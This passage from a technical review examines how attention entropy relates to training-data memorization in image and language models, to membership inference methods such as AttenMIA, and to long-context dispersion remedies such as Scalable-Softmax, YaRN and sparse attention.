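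Kim and No give more direct evidence about which tokens matter. They took 458 prompts that reliably reproduce a training image in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and replaced some of the 77 vectors with zeros. The average similarity to the original output was 0.42 when they zeroed every word vector and kept the end and padding vectors, but 0.04, with incoherent images, when they kept the word vectors and zeroed the end and padding vectors.

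The cause seems to be the padding. CLIP's training optimizes only the end token's vector to represent a sentence, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 fills unused positions by repeating that token. All the known memorized prompts have fewer than 40 tokens, so the model receives more than 30 near-copies of the same summary. Replacing the padding with exclamation marks and masking the end token greatly reduced memorization without harming image quality. Kim and No add that Stable Diffusion 2.1, which pads differently, rarely reproduces training images exactly. This is weaker evidence, because version 2 also had fewer duplicates in its training data.

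Near-identical padding vectors also make entropy hard to interpret. If a head divides its attention among 30 copies, its output is almost the same whatever the split, but its entropy can be anything from 0 to ln 30, or 3.40 nats. Some of the high entropy of memorized prompts may come from this duplication.

None of these studies changed the entropy while leaving every token accessible, for example by changing the attention temperature. Without that test, the evidence favors access to particular tokens as the explanation for copying, and gives little reason to think that entropy itself causes or prevents it.

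### Choosing tokens for each prompt

If particular tokens cause the copying, a fixed rule about summary tokens should fail when a different token is the trigger. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026) reports this failure with template memorization. The end token received no more attention than in ordinary prompts, and less in the early steps, while attention to other tokens spiked sharply.

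Their method, GUARD, checks for these spikes at every step. For each token, it records the highest attention from any image position. It flags tokens whose value is far above the average and reduces their scores before the softmax. It then steers the image toward the prediction made with the weakened attention and away from the original prediction. The table gives the average similarity to training images for prompts whose similarity started above 0.7. Each method was tuned for the lowest similarity within a limit on how much agreement with the prompt could be lost.

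| Method | Version 1.4, verbatim | Version 1.4, template | Version 2.0, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.735 |
| Ren and colleagues | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.356 |
| Weakened spikes only | 0.109 | 0.530 | 0.193 |
| GUARD | 0.079 | 0.517 | 0.193 |

Ren and colleagues' method nearly matches the newer ones on verbatim copies but does clearly worse on templates. A method that adjusts the starting noise beat GUARD on templates in version 1.4, reaching 0.479. GUARD is less selective than it sounds. For verbatim copies, Zhao and colleagues tuned the threshold for weakening spikes alone to between 0.01 and 0.05 standard deviations above the mean, which flags nearly every token with above-average attention.

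Lian and colleagues found a smaller gap between the two kinds of memorization. At its strongest setting, Ren and colleagues' method reduced template similarity in version 1.4 from 0.43 to 0.10, but it also lowered the score for agreement between image and prompt by about a quarter, more than Zhao and colleagues' limit would have allowed. A milder setting lowered the agreement score by about a tenth and reduced similarity to 0.33.

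The method also depends on its detector if developers apply it only to flagged prompts. When Huang and colleagues tested it this way on the original version 1.4, the share of outputs that were copies fell from 57% to 29%. In a fine-tuned version with weaker memorization, every reported measure was the same as without mitigation, so the detector had probably flagged no prompts.

### A few heads, or the shape of the probability

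Lian and colleagues look for the attention heads responsible for memorization rather than the tokens. They score each head by one minus the cosine similarity between its attention with the prompt and its attention with an empty prompt. In memorized cases, a few heads in the first four layers have unusually high scores. Suppressing the three highest-scoring heads in each of these layers greatly reduced copying, suppressing three random heads reduced it moderately, and suppressing the three lowest-scoring heads did almost nothing. This is good causal evidence because each test suppresses the same number of heads.

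Their final method subtracts from each selected head's output the part that lies along the difference between the head's outputs with and without the prompt. It does not change the head's attention weights. Applied to the first four layers of version 1.4, it reduced average similarity from 0.51 to 0.16, so copying can fall sharply without any direct change to attention entropy.

Entropy was less useful for choosing heads. Zhao and colleagues ranked heads by attention to the trigger token divided by entropy, which favors sharply focused heads. Weakening attention only in the top-ranked heads left verbatim similarity at about 0.3, compared with 0.1 when they weakened it in all heads of the same layers. Lian and colleagues got better results with a few heads, possibly because they ranked heads differently or edited the outputs directly.

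Other detectors don't use attention. A diffusion model's noise prediction also estimates which direction leads to more probable images, and a memorized image forms a sharp peak in that probability. Asthana and Belagiannis run the model twice on the same pure noise, once as if at the first step of generation and once as if near the end. Their score combines the size of the prompt's effect in the first run with how closely the direction of that effect matches the model's unprompted direction in the second. The idea is that close to a memorized image, both directions lead to the same peak. Huang and colleagues measure how far the image moves at each step and flag movements outside the normal range for 50 ordinary prompts. Correcting these movements during generation eliminated copies above the 0.5 threshold in version 1.4.

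Newer methods also modify attention. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026) redistributes attention among the prompt's tokens and amplifies their contribution to the image, so that preventing a memorized image doesn't also weaken the prompt's influence.

Nearly all these results come from versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion. Version 3 replaces the U-Net with a transformer, and Zhao and colleagues could not apply Ren and colleagues' method to it. With version 3, only 39 of Webster's 500 prompts gave a similarity above 0.3. But Webster collected the prompts for older models, so version 3 may have memorized other images that these prompts don't reveal.

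## Memorized text and concentrated attention

Language models reproduce parts of their training data, sometimes word for word. One theory is that a model recalls an exact text when its attention heads focus almost entirely on a few tokens and copy information from them, so memorized text should have low attention entropy. Two studies from 2026 found slightly more concentrated attention on text from the training data than on other text, but the difference may reflect the kind of text rather than the model's memory of it.

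A model is usually said to have memorized a text verbatim if, given the first k tokens (often 32), it reproduces the next k exactly when it always picks the most probable token. Membership inference is the separate task of judging whether a text was in the training data at all, since models can't repeat most of what they trained on. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) sampled a million sequences from the training data of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, and found that the model had memorized about 9,000 of them.

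### A small gap in entropy

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) compared memorized texts with an equal number of texts from the same training data that the model failed to continue exactly. In Pythia-2.8B, attention entropy averaged 2.08 nats per head on the memorized texts and 2.21 on the others, a gap of 0.13. In GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the gap was only 0.02.

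The difference was larger in extreme cases. The number of times a head gave a single token more than 95% of its attention was 40% higher on memorized text in Pythia-2.8B and 76% higher in GPT-2-XL. An average over all heads and positions mostly hides these peaks. These sharply focused heads also attended to the same token as each other more often. They may have been retrieving the same text, but heads attending to the same attention sink would also match, and the count includes them.

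The models' outputs separated memorized text from other text much more clearly. In Pythia-2.8B, the margin between the scores of the two most likely next tokens averaged 8.79 on memorized text and 2.01 on the rest. Outputs are therefore probably a better starting point for detecting memorized text.

### Memory or predictability?

Some texts count as memorized because they are easy to guess. If a prompt contains the numbers 265 and 266 at the start of successive lines, a model can continue with 267 whether or not it has seen the document. Attention heads can also copy from obvious earlier tokens in such a text, so their attention may be concentrated for reasons unrelated to memorization.

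Huang and colleagues looked at sequences that Pythia-6.9B had apparently memorized even though they were rare in its training data. Just over half followed templates, and most of the others were variants of common texts or continued a pattern such as a number sequence. The model could already produce some of the sequences before it was trained on them.

They also measured this effect in a controlled experiment. They continued training two copies of a partly trained Pythia model with 160 million parameters on the same data, but repeatedly inserted new texts into the data for one copy. The copy trained without these texts still correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the other copy had memorized.

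Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, found that attention differs between guessed and recalled text. They trained small image-recognition networks on three Pythia models' attention maps for 64-token passages. The networks sorted the passages into three groups: text the model couldn't reproduce, text it could reproduce mainly by guessing, and other memorized text, which the paper calls recalled. The F1 score was at least 89% for every group. Attention therefore contains a lot of information about memorization, but the networks were given which tokens received attention in each layer, and entropy doesn't record which tokens those were.

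Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro didn't match their two groups for predictability, and they list a matched comparison as future work. For now, the gap of 0.13 nats is weak evidence that memorization itself concentrates attention.

### Removing attention heads

In their main experiment, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed heads that a model didn't seem to need. They gave every head an on-off switch and left the model's parameters unchanged. An optimizer then searched for settings that switched off as many heads as possible without increasing prediction error on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For comparison, they removed the same number of heads at random and averaged the results of five runs. The table uses the 32-token definition of memorization.

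| Model and heads removed | Heads left | WikiText perplexity | Memorized texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL, none | 1,200 | 10.08 | 5,540 |
| GPT-2-XL, selected | 471 | 9.16 | 473 |
| GPT-2-XL, random | 471 | 146.82 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B, none | 1,024 | 7.56 | 20,000 |
| Pythia-2.8B, selected | 628 | 7.32 | 2,875 |
| Pythia-2.8B, random | 628 | 18.30 | 4,326 |
| Pythia-6.9B, none | 1,024 | 6.90 | 20,000 |
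| Pythia-6.9B, selected | 650 | 6.73 | 3,500 |
| Pythia-6.9B, random | 650 | 17.20 | 4,751 |

Removing 729 selected attention heads from GPT-2-XL eliminated 91.5% of its memorized texts and slightly improved its predictions on WikiText. Removing 729 random heads eliminated even more, but only because it left the model hardly able to predict any text. A fall in memorization is therefore not very informative unless the model can still predict other text well.

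The random runs also suggest that the choice of heads mattered more for keeping the model intact than for removing memorized text. Removing heads at random eliminated most of the memorized texts in all three models. When the researchers selected heads using another benchmark, LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, they got a different set of heads, and memorization again fell sharply. These results would be expected if memorization depends on many heads.

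Exact recitation is also easy to disrupt, because a single wrong token ends it. If a pruned model got each token right 93% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all 32 tokens only about one time in ten. A large fall in the number of memorized texts may therefore reflect a fairly small change in the model, which may still contain most of the information. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro caution that their result doesn't guarantee privacy, since longer prompts or other ways of choosing tokens might still recover the text.

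The improvement in perplexity is weak evidence that the pruned model is better in general. The selection and the test both used WikiText, though different parts of it, so the model may only be better adapted to Wikipedia articles. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro tested each pruned model only on the benchmark that had guided its pruning, so it could be worse at other tasks, such as recalling facts or using long documents.

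### The gap reverses

After pruning, the entropy gap in Pythia-2.8B shrank from 0.13 to 0.04 nats. In GPT-2-XL the gap reversed, and the formerly memorized texts had entropy 0.10 nats higher than the others, though they still produced more of the extreme peaks per head. A detector that treats low average entropy as a sign of memorization would give the wrong answer for the pruned GPT-2-XL. Image generators can also show higher entropy for memorized prompts, but for a different reason.

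The remaining heads had much more diffuse attention than the original heads did on average. On memorized text in GPT-2-XL, mean entropy rose from 1.27 to 3.53 nats. The loss of low-entropy heads could explain this rise. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro rule that out because the selection didn't use entropy, but a head that attends mostly to an attention sink has low entropy and contributes little, so it is a natural candidate for removal anyway.

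Before pruning, the entropies of all 1,200 heads on memorized text added up to 1,528 nats. If the 729 removed heads had all had zero entropy, the other 471 would have averaged 3.24 nats. They averaged 3.53 after pruning, so changes in the surviving heads must account for at least 0.29 nats of the rise in average entropy. The choice of which heads to remove could account for the other 1.97.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro call their evidence for the mechanism correlational. Pruning heads reduced the sharp attention peaks, the agreement between heads, and the model's confidence together. In GPT-2-XL, the margin between the top two tokens fell from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorized text, but only from 2.02 to 1.76 on other text. Less concentrated attention may have caused the loss of confidence, or removing the heads may have caused both in some other way. A better test would keep all the heads and change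 only how sharply they attend.

### AttenMIA

Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *AttenMIA*, used attention for membership inference. They first measured how far each token's attention weights were from uniform, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For T tokens this is

Σⱼ aⱼ ln(aⱼ / (1/T)) = ln T + Σⱼ aⱼ ln aⱼ = ln T − H.

For texts of the same length, this measure rises by as much as attention entropy falls. In the four-token example from the start of this report, it is 1.39 − 0.94, or 0.45. In every layer of OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, texts from the training data had higher values, and therefore lower entropy, than other texts, though the difference was small in some layers.

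The paper's best-known result comes from a classifier that uses other measurements. One version compares each head's attention with that of the corresponding head in the next layer. Another measures how much the attention changes when the text changes slightly. The paper doesn't list the sharpness measure as an input to either version, so we can learn little about entropy from the classifier's accuracy. The paper is inconsistent about whether small changes to the text affect attention more for members or for non-members.

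On 32-token passages from the WikiMIA benchmark, the version based on changes to the text reached an AUROC of 0.996 with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. It caught 87.9% of members at a false-alarm rate of 1%. WikiMIA's members come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its non-members come from pages about events after the start of 2023.

### Telling the groups apart by date

A reader could do well on WikiMIA without access to a language model, since a passage that mentions February 2023 can't come from a page written before 2017. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested methods that look only at the text. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a simple rule based on the latest date in a passage identified 52.3% of members, and a classifier based on which words a passage contains identified 94.7%. The best result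 published at the time for a method that used a model was 43.2%.

This doesn't prove that AttenMIA relies on dates, but results on this benchmark can't rule it out. Like the word-based classifier, AttenMIA learns from labelled examples of both groups, so it can pick up any difference between them. Attention depends on the words in the text, and a head may well respond differently to "2014" and "2023". Most of the methods it outperformed use a fixed score, such as the model's prediction error, and are less able to learn such differences. Zaree and colleagues also used WikiMIA to show the gap in sharpness, so the same doubt applies to their evidence about entropy.

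Choosing texts from closer dates helps, but may not be enough. Das and colleagues also examined a benchmark of scientific preprints whose members date from February 2023 and non-members from March. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a phrase from a conference template. Classifying papers by a few telltale words caught 2.7% of members at a false-alarm rate of 1%, slightly more than the 2.5% caught by the best published method.

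Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that the problem is more fundamental when someone wants to prove that a company used their text. Convincing proof requires knowing how often the test would flag that text if the model had not trained on it. Measuring that rate would require retraining the model without the text, which outsiders can't do, and testing other, newer texts doesn't measure it.

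They propose some alternatives that avoid this problem. For example, a publisher could add a random nine-digit number to an article before releasing it, and later check where that number ranks among the billion possibilities by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model never trained on the article, the chance that the number ranks among the top 1,000 is at most one in a million. Getting the model to reproduce a passage exactly is also strong evidence that it trained on the passage, provided the passage is too long and specific to guess.

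### Better-matched texts

Zaree and colleagues also tested AttenMIA on MIMIR, a benchmark built from the Pile, the Pythia models' training data. The Pile has an official test set, so members and non-members can come from the same sources, without the six-year gap in WikiMIA. The results for Pythia-6.9B varied widely.

| Type of text | AUROC, AttenMIA | AUROC, best other method | Members AttenMIA caught at 1% false alarms |
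|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 1.00 | 0.86 | 99% |
| Code from GitHub | 1.00 | 0.88 | 95% |
| Biomedical papers | 0.97 | 0.72 | 64% |
| Scientific preprints | 0.94 | 0.69 | 55% |
| Wikipedia | 0.73 | 0.64 | 21% |
| Hacker News discussions | 0.72 | about 0.6 | 19% |
| Web pages | 0.71 | 0.54 | 6% |

AttenMIA's AUROC fell from almost perfect on WikiMIA to 0.73 on Wikipedia. The two tests also used different models and passages, but much of the WikiMIA result probably came from the dates. AttenMIA still beat the other methods on every type of text, so it may detect something that they miss.

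The almost perfect scores on mathematics and code need more explanation, because it is hard to see why a model's attention would reveal nearly every mathematics problem in its training data but hardly any web pages. One possibility is that members and non-members in some of these groups still differ as texts. Zaree and colleagues don't specify which of MIMIR's splits they used or report results for a classifier that ignores the model, which would have been the most useful comparison.

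Zaree and colleagues also tested Pythia models trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates. Models memorize repeated text much more readily, so removing duplicates should make AttenMIA less accurate if it detects memorization. On code and Hacker News discussions, the AUROC of both versions of the classifier changed by no more than 0.02. They conclude that removing duplicates is a poor defense. The result would also make sense if the classifier responds to differences between the texts rather than to memorization.

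In another test, the AttenMIA paper has GPT-2 continue short snippets from the web and compares its output with the real continuations. AttenMIA's score correlated at 0.48 with the amount of overlap, compared with 0.32 for the best alternative. The test included only the 1,000 outputs with the most overlap and the 1,000 with the least, which tends to inflate correlations. One of the paper's two examples of a successful detection is an alphabetical list of countries, which a model could produce without having memorized any particular page.

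### Where models store memorized text

If sharp attention were the main way models memorize text, training would have to change the attention heads. Huang and colleagues tested this by inserting new texts into the training data of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and training only some of its parameters. When a text appeared once in every 10,000 training examples, a model with frozen attention heads memorized about 40 tokens of it, roughly 80% as many as a model with no frozen parameters. When the text appeared once in every 50,000 examples, the model could not memorize it by training only the feed-forward layers or only the attention heads.

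They conclude that the feed-forward layers are necessary for memorization, and that a model can mostly reuse the attention it has already learned if the text appears often enough. The comparison slightly favors the feed-forward layers because they hold 35% of the model's parameters, while the attention heads hold 17%. Freezing a head's parameters also doesn't fix its attention weights. The feed-forward layers were still learning, so they could change the vectors that later heads received, and therefore the queries and keys computed from those vectors. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether attention became sharper.

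Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, modified trained models one layer at a time, making every token in that layer attend only to itself so the layer no longer moved information between tokens. They tested six Pythia and GPT-Neo models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters on texts the models had memorized.

Bypassing attention in an early layer usually destroyed the model's ability to write coherent text. Bypassing it in a layer from the last quarter of the model greatly reduced memorization but had little effect on perplexity or on benchmarks of reasoning and language understanding. The effect on memorization was weaker in larger models. Bypassing attention in a whole quarter of the layers almost eliminated exact recitation, and performance fell least when that was the last quarter.

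Bypassing attention gives every head in the layer an entropy of zero and reduces memorization. In the pruning experiment, memorization also fell, while the surviving heads had higher entropy. Both interventions disrupt the flow of information between tokens, so that flow looks more important for recitation than the level of entropy.

Menta and colleagues explain the difference between layers with a bound on how much the bypass can change a token's vector. If the feed-forward layer is close to linear, the change is at most

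(1 + ‖W‖) M (1 − α),

plus an error term for the linear approximation. Here α is the attention the token already gave itself, M is the largest distance between its vector and any other token's, and ‖W‖ is the most that the feed-forward layer can stretch a vector. Later layers can amplify the change, so a bypass near the end of the network has less opportunity to do damage.

This helps explain why models keep working after a late bypass, but it doesn't show that the late layers store memorized text. A small disturbance can end an exact recitation while leaving most benchmark answers unchanged. The frozen-head experiment suggests that the model learns the text mainly in its feed-forward layers. The two findings are compatible, because a model may store a text in its feed-forward layers and still need attention to bring together the tokens that trigger it.

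Dentan and colleagues suggest that other research may have linked memorization to early layers because it included many texts that a model can guess. In their analysis, guessed texts depended mostly on lower layers, where tokens attend to earlier repetitions, while recalled texts depended on short-range attention in the last few layers. Stoehr and colleagues (2024) had traced memorization to a head in a lower layer, but 54% of their texts were code, which is often easy to guess. Dentan and colleagues' evidence about layers is indirect because it comes from networks trained to classify attention maps. A direct test would repeat the bypass experiment separately for guessed and recalled texts.

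## Long contexts and the sharpening of attention

Language models often become less accurate as their input gets longer, even when it contains the fact they need. One possible cause is dispersion. Softmax gives every token some weight, so each extra token takes attention away from the relevant one. Many proposed remedies sharpen attention on long texts, which lowers its entropy.

Suppose a head gives the relevant token a score 5 higher than every other token's. The exponential of 5 is about 148, so among 101 tokens the relevant one gets a weight of 148 / (148 + 100), or 0.60. Among 10,001 tokens it gets 148 / (148 + 10,000), or 0.015. Restoring the weight to 0.60 would take a score gap of about 9.6. Every tenfold increase in length raises the gap needed by ln 10, or about 2.3.

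A relevant token with a small attention weight can still strongly affect the output. If the irrelevant tokens' value vectors are equally long and point in random directions, they mostly cancel out. The relevant token's contribution is then about 15 times as large as the sum of the others in a context of 101 tokens, but only 1.5 times as large in a context of 10,001. Real value vectors may cancel less completely.

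### Why attention must eventually disperse

If attention scores stay within fixed limits, attention must spread out as the text grows. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that this condition holds for a broad class of transformers. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its input vectors come from a finite set. Feed-forward layers are continuous, so they map bounded inputs to bounded outputs. Attention takes a weighted average of value vectors, and this average can't be longer than the longest of them. The queries, keys and scores therefore have limits that don't depend on the length of the text.

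If δ is the difference between the highest and lowest scores and τ is the temperature, none of the n tokens can receive a weight above e^(δ/τ) / n.

The theorem assumes that every head can attend to the whole text and that the temperature is fixed and above zero. It doesn't cover heads that attend only to nearby tokens, attention weights that don't have to add up to one, or a temperature that keeps falling as the text grows.

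The bound also barely constrains some heads at practical lengths. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread δ in Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average across heads in Gemma 2B was 5.7, which allows no token more than about 7% of the attention at that length. But the largest value was 14.8, and a head with that spread could still give one token half its attention among 2.6 million tokens. In Gemma 7B the largest value was 32.7, which raises that number above 100 trillion. Dispersion is inevitable as contexts grow without limit, but the sharpest heads could in principle avoid it at any length now in use.

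### Adaptive temperature

Veličković and colleagues trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. The model was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items but only 53.8% of the time with 1,024. Setting the temperature to zero would sharpen attention so that all of it goes to the highest-scoring item, but that is sometimes the wrong item, and the right one would then get no weight.

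Their compromise, adaptive temperature, uses entropy as both a signal and a control. They collected examples in which the largest item didn't have the highest score, found the temperature that gave it the most weight in each, and fitted a curve to predict that temperature from the entropy H:

τ = 1 / (−1.791 + 4.917H − 2.3H² + 0.481H³ − 0.037H⁴).

The model first computes its attention as usual and measures the entropy. If the formula gives a temperature below 1, the model recomputes the softmax at that temperature; otherwise, it leaves the temperature unchanged.

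Setting the attention temperature according to entropy improved accuracy without any retraining, from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items, the largest gain at any size, and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. The formula limits the benefit. With the published coefficients, the temperature never falls below about 0.41, so the dispersion theorem still applies. Above an entropy of about 5.9 nats, the formula gives a temperature above 1 and the correction stops, even though attention is most diffuse there.

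The same formula worked poorly when the researchers applied it to Gemma 2B only after training. They tested the model on CLRS-Text, where it had to carry out algorithms on numbers written as text. One number often takes several tokens, so a head that concentrates on a single token misses part of it. When they also used adaptive temperature during fine-tuning, the model beat an ordinary fine-tuned one on nearly all of the 30 algorithms. It lagged on a few, including heapsort and bubble sort. The inputs for these are longer than those used to fit the formula.

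### Scaling the scores with length

Since the gap needed grows with the logarithm of the length n, a simpler remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor proportional to ln n. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) tested this in translation. The scaling helped significantly when models trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens translated longer ones, but made no significant difference when the training and test sentences had similar lengths.

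Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, lets each head learn its own factor c:

aⱼ = exp(c ln(n) sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(c ln(n) sₖ).

When attention scores are multiplied by c log n, where n is the number of tokens, a token whose original score leads all the others by g gets a weight that approaches 1 as the text grows if cg is above 1, and 0 if cg is below 1. For example, with g = 5 and c set so that the scores are unchanged at 101 tokens, the scaling roughly doubles the scores at 10,001 tokens. The leading token's weight is then 0.68, compared with 0.015 without scaling.

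Nakanishi trained models with 162 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens, then tested whether they could recall a seven-digit number linked to a city. The model with Scalable-Softmax did this reasonably well at up to about ten times the training length, while the ordinary model failed beyond short texts. At 8,000 tokens, even the ordinary model's best attention head gave the number almost no attention. Switching an already trained model to Scalable-Softmax helped less and worsened its predictions on short texts. Using Scalable-Softmax only for the last eighth of training brought the prediction error close to that of a model trained with it throughout, but retrieval remained much worse.

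This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dispersion. To run the models on longer texts, Nakanishi changed a constant in their position encoding by a factor of 50 without retraining them. This made the ordinary model worse even on short texts, so part of Scalable-Softmax's advantage may come from tolerating unfamiliar positions better.

Nor is ln n always the right multiplier. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, prove that the best growth rate depends on how many rivals score close to the top token. If N(t) is the number of tokens within t of the highest score, counting the top token itself, the critical multiplier is the largest value of

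ln N(t) / t

over all gaps t above zero. If the multiplier grows more slowly than this, the two largest weights become indistinguishable. If it grows faster, entropy collapses to zero. In the example, all 10,000 rivals are 5 below the top, so the critical value is ln(10,001) / 5, or 1.84. Multiplying the scores by 1.84 gives the relevant token exactly half the attention. A single extra rival only 0.1 below the top would raise the critical value to 6.9.

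They also found different growth rates. Qwen-7B-Chat, which was trained on texts of about 8,000 tokens, predicted longer texts best when the multiplier grew as ln n to the power of 2 to 2.5. Qwen itself uses a power of 1. In a GPT-2 model that learned a separate multiplier for each length, the best-fitting power was only 0.4 to 0.5. Nakanishi had fitted similar data with a power of 1, but also allowed an additive constant.

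### YaRN

Most current language models represent position with RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, so the attention score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. Some pairs of coordinates rotate quickly, but others rotate so slowly that they never complete a turn during training. Longer texts therefore produce angles that did not occur in training.

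Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, slow down these slow rotations to keep them within the familiar range and leave the fast ones alone. They also lower the attention temperature according to

√(1/τ) = 0.1 ln r + 1,

where r is the new maximum length divided by the original one. Extending a model to 16 times its original length multiplies the scores by about 1.63. After a short fine-tuning on texts of about 64,000 tokens, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters recalled a number hidden in filler text with 99.4% accuracy at lengths up to about 128,000. Its original limit was about 4,000.

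Peng and colleagues tested how much of this comes from the temperature in an ablation. They extended an older LLaMA model's context window from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens and measured its perplexity on long mathematical documents. The unmodified model had a perplexity of 4.05 at 2,048 tokens.

| Change to the model | Fine-tuned | At 2,048 tokens | At 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions only | No | 6.04 | above 10 |
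| Positions and temperature | No | 4.61 | 3.45 |
| Positions only | Yes | 4.14 | 2.81 |
| Positions and temperature | Yes | 4.19 | 2.77 |

Without fine-tuning, the model was usable only with the lower temperature. After 400 steps of fine-tuning, the temperature hardly mattered. The lower temperature also helped at 2,048 tokens, where the text didn't exceed the training length, so it can't only be correcting for extra tokens. It probably also compensates for the altered positions, which may make scores less distinct.

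*Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples* (2024) explains the benefit by saying that attention entropy rises as the context gets longer, but it found a steady rise in only the first two layers. YaRN applies the same temperature to every layer.

### Setting weights to zero

Another approach replaces softmax with a function that can ignore a token completely. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* uses α-entmax, which computes

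aⱼ = max(0, (α − 1)sⱼ − t)^(1/(α−1)),

with the threshold t chosen so that the weights add up to one. As α approaches 1 this becomes softmax. With α = 1.5, a token that leads every other by at least 2 gets all the attention, whether there are 100 others or 10,000. The entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of tokens with nonzero weight, though that number can itself grow with the text.

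A fixed α can also make a head ignore too much of the text. The paper therefore adds a multiplier, δ + β(ln n)^γ, where δ is a constant and each head computes β and γ from the current token. Since γ can be negative, a head can make its attention either sharper or softer as the text grows. The paper compares this version, ASEntmax, with the alternatives in 420-million-parameter models trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. The models had to find a "needle", a fact hidden in filler text.

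| Attention | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.4% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Scalable-Softmax | 99.8% | 92.0% | 75.2% |
| α-entmax | 99.8% | 21.6% | 1.2% |
| ASEntmax | 100.0% | 99.8% | 97.4% |

Plain α-entmax, which can set attention weights to exactly zero, failed almost as badly as softmax at 16,000 tokens, so exact zeros were not enough by themselves. Adjusting the scores for length helped much more, and combining this adjustment with α-entmax worked best.

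The ranking was different on other tasks. When models trained on sequences of 64 tokens had to copy sequences 16 times as long, softmax was right 99.4% of the time and plain α-entmax 0.2%. None of the methods could sort sequences eight times the training length.

Many sparse methods instead pick a fixed number of tokens or blocks and apply softmax only to those. If a head keeps k tokens, its entropy can't exceed ln k. According to *DashAttention* (2026), dispersion can return in the selection step. Groups of heads often have to share one selection, and existing methods combine their scores with a softmax over the whole text, which becomes more dispersed as the text grows.

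### What recent models use

Meta's Llama 4 Scout, released in 2025, alternates RoPE layers with layers that have no position encoding, and scales the attention temperature at inference (*The Llama 4 Herd*, 2026).

YaRN's temperature doesn't suit every newer model. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 512,000-token prompts. Cancelling the temperature change while keeping YaRN's altered positions improved the results with both full and sparse attention. Qwen3.5-2B also did best without the temperature change. This is unsurprising, since Peng and colleagues fitted their formula to LLaMA models from 2023.

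Sharper attention can help even when the temperature doesn't depend on length. *Learning to Focus* (2025) trained models with a constant temperature below 1. In a model with 2.7 billion parameters, every value tried between 0.3 and 0.6 beat the usual 1 on standard benchmarks, and 0.4 was best. In the larger training run, the lower temperature also improved learning from examples in the prompt at every length tested. A temperature of 0.4 has the same effect as multiplying all the query weights by 2.5, which an ordinary model could learn to do, so the benefit probably comes from how the change affects training.

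### Matching the entropy of short texts

If high entropy itself caused failures on long texts, restoring its usual level should fix them. Chi, Fan and Rudnicky tried this with Google's Flan-T5 models in *Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation* (2023). In the XL version, average entropy on one retrieval task rose from 3.47 nats at 512 tokens to 6.63 at about 15,000, and the average largest attention weight fell from 0.28 to 0.12.

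They then chose a single temperature for all heads in one of three ways. They either set it to restore the average largest weight, set it to restore the average entropy, or calculated it from the lengths alone, as the natural logarithm of 512 divided by that of the new length. The table gives average accuracy on three kinds of retrieval task with inputs of up to about 15,000 tokens.

| Model | Unchanged | Largest weight restored | Entropy restored | Length only |
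|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large | 76% | 92% | 48% | 76% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 87% | 93% | 92% | 92% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 97% | 98% | 92% | 97% |

Restoring the entropy to its short-text level helped one model and hurt the other two. It cut Flan-T5-Large's accuracy at naming the first of 25 topics in a conversation from 83% to 3%, whereas restoring the largest attention weight raised it to 98%. Accuracy probably fell because some heads average over the whole text and should have higher entropy when the text is longer, so bringing the average entropy across heads back down made other heads too sharp. Lowering the temperature can therefore help, but the entropy of short texts is a poor target.

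### Context blocks encoded separately

Entropy can also rise without any extra text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor*, studied a shortcut that splits the context into blocks and encodes each one separately. Context tokens attend only to earlier tokens in the same block, and position numbers restart in each block. The question at the end can attend to everything. With P blocks, encoding the context takes roughly 1/P as much attention computation as encoding it whole.

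The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B without further training, even though the model had never been trained on text encoded this way. These results are for inputs of 8,000 tokens.

| Blocks | Classification from examples | Questions about documents | Recall of hidden items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.0% | 60.3% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 50.8% | 81.6% |
| 16 | 34.0% | 41.8% | 2.2% |
| 64 | 10.8% | 33.0% | 0.0% |

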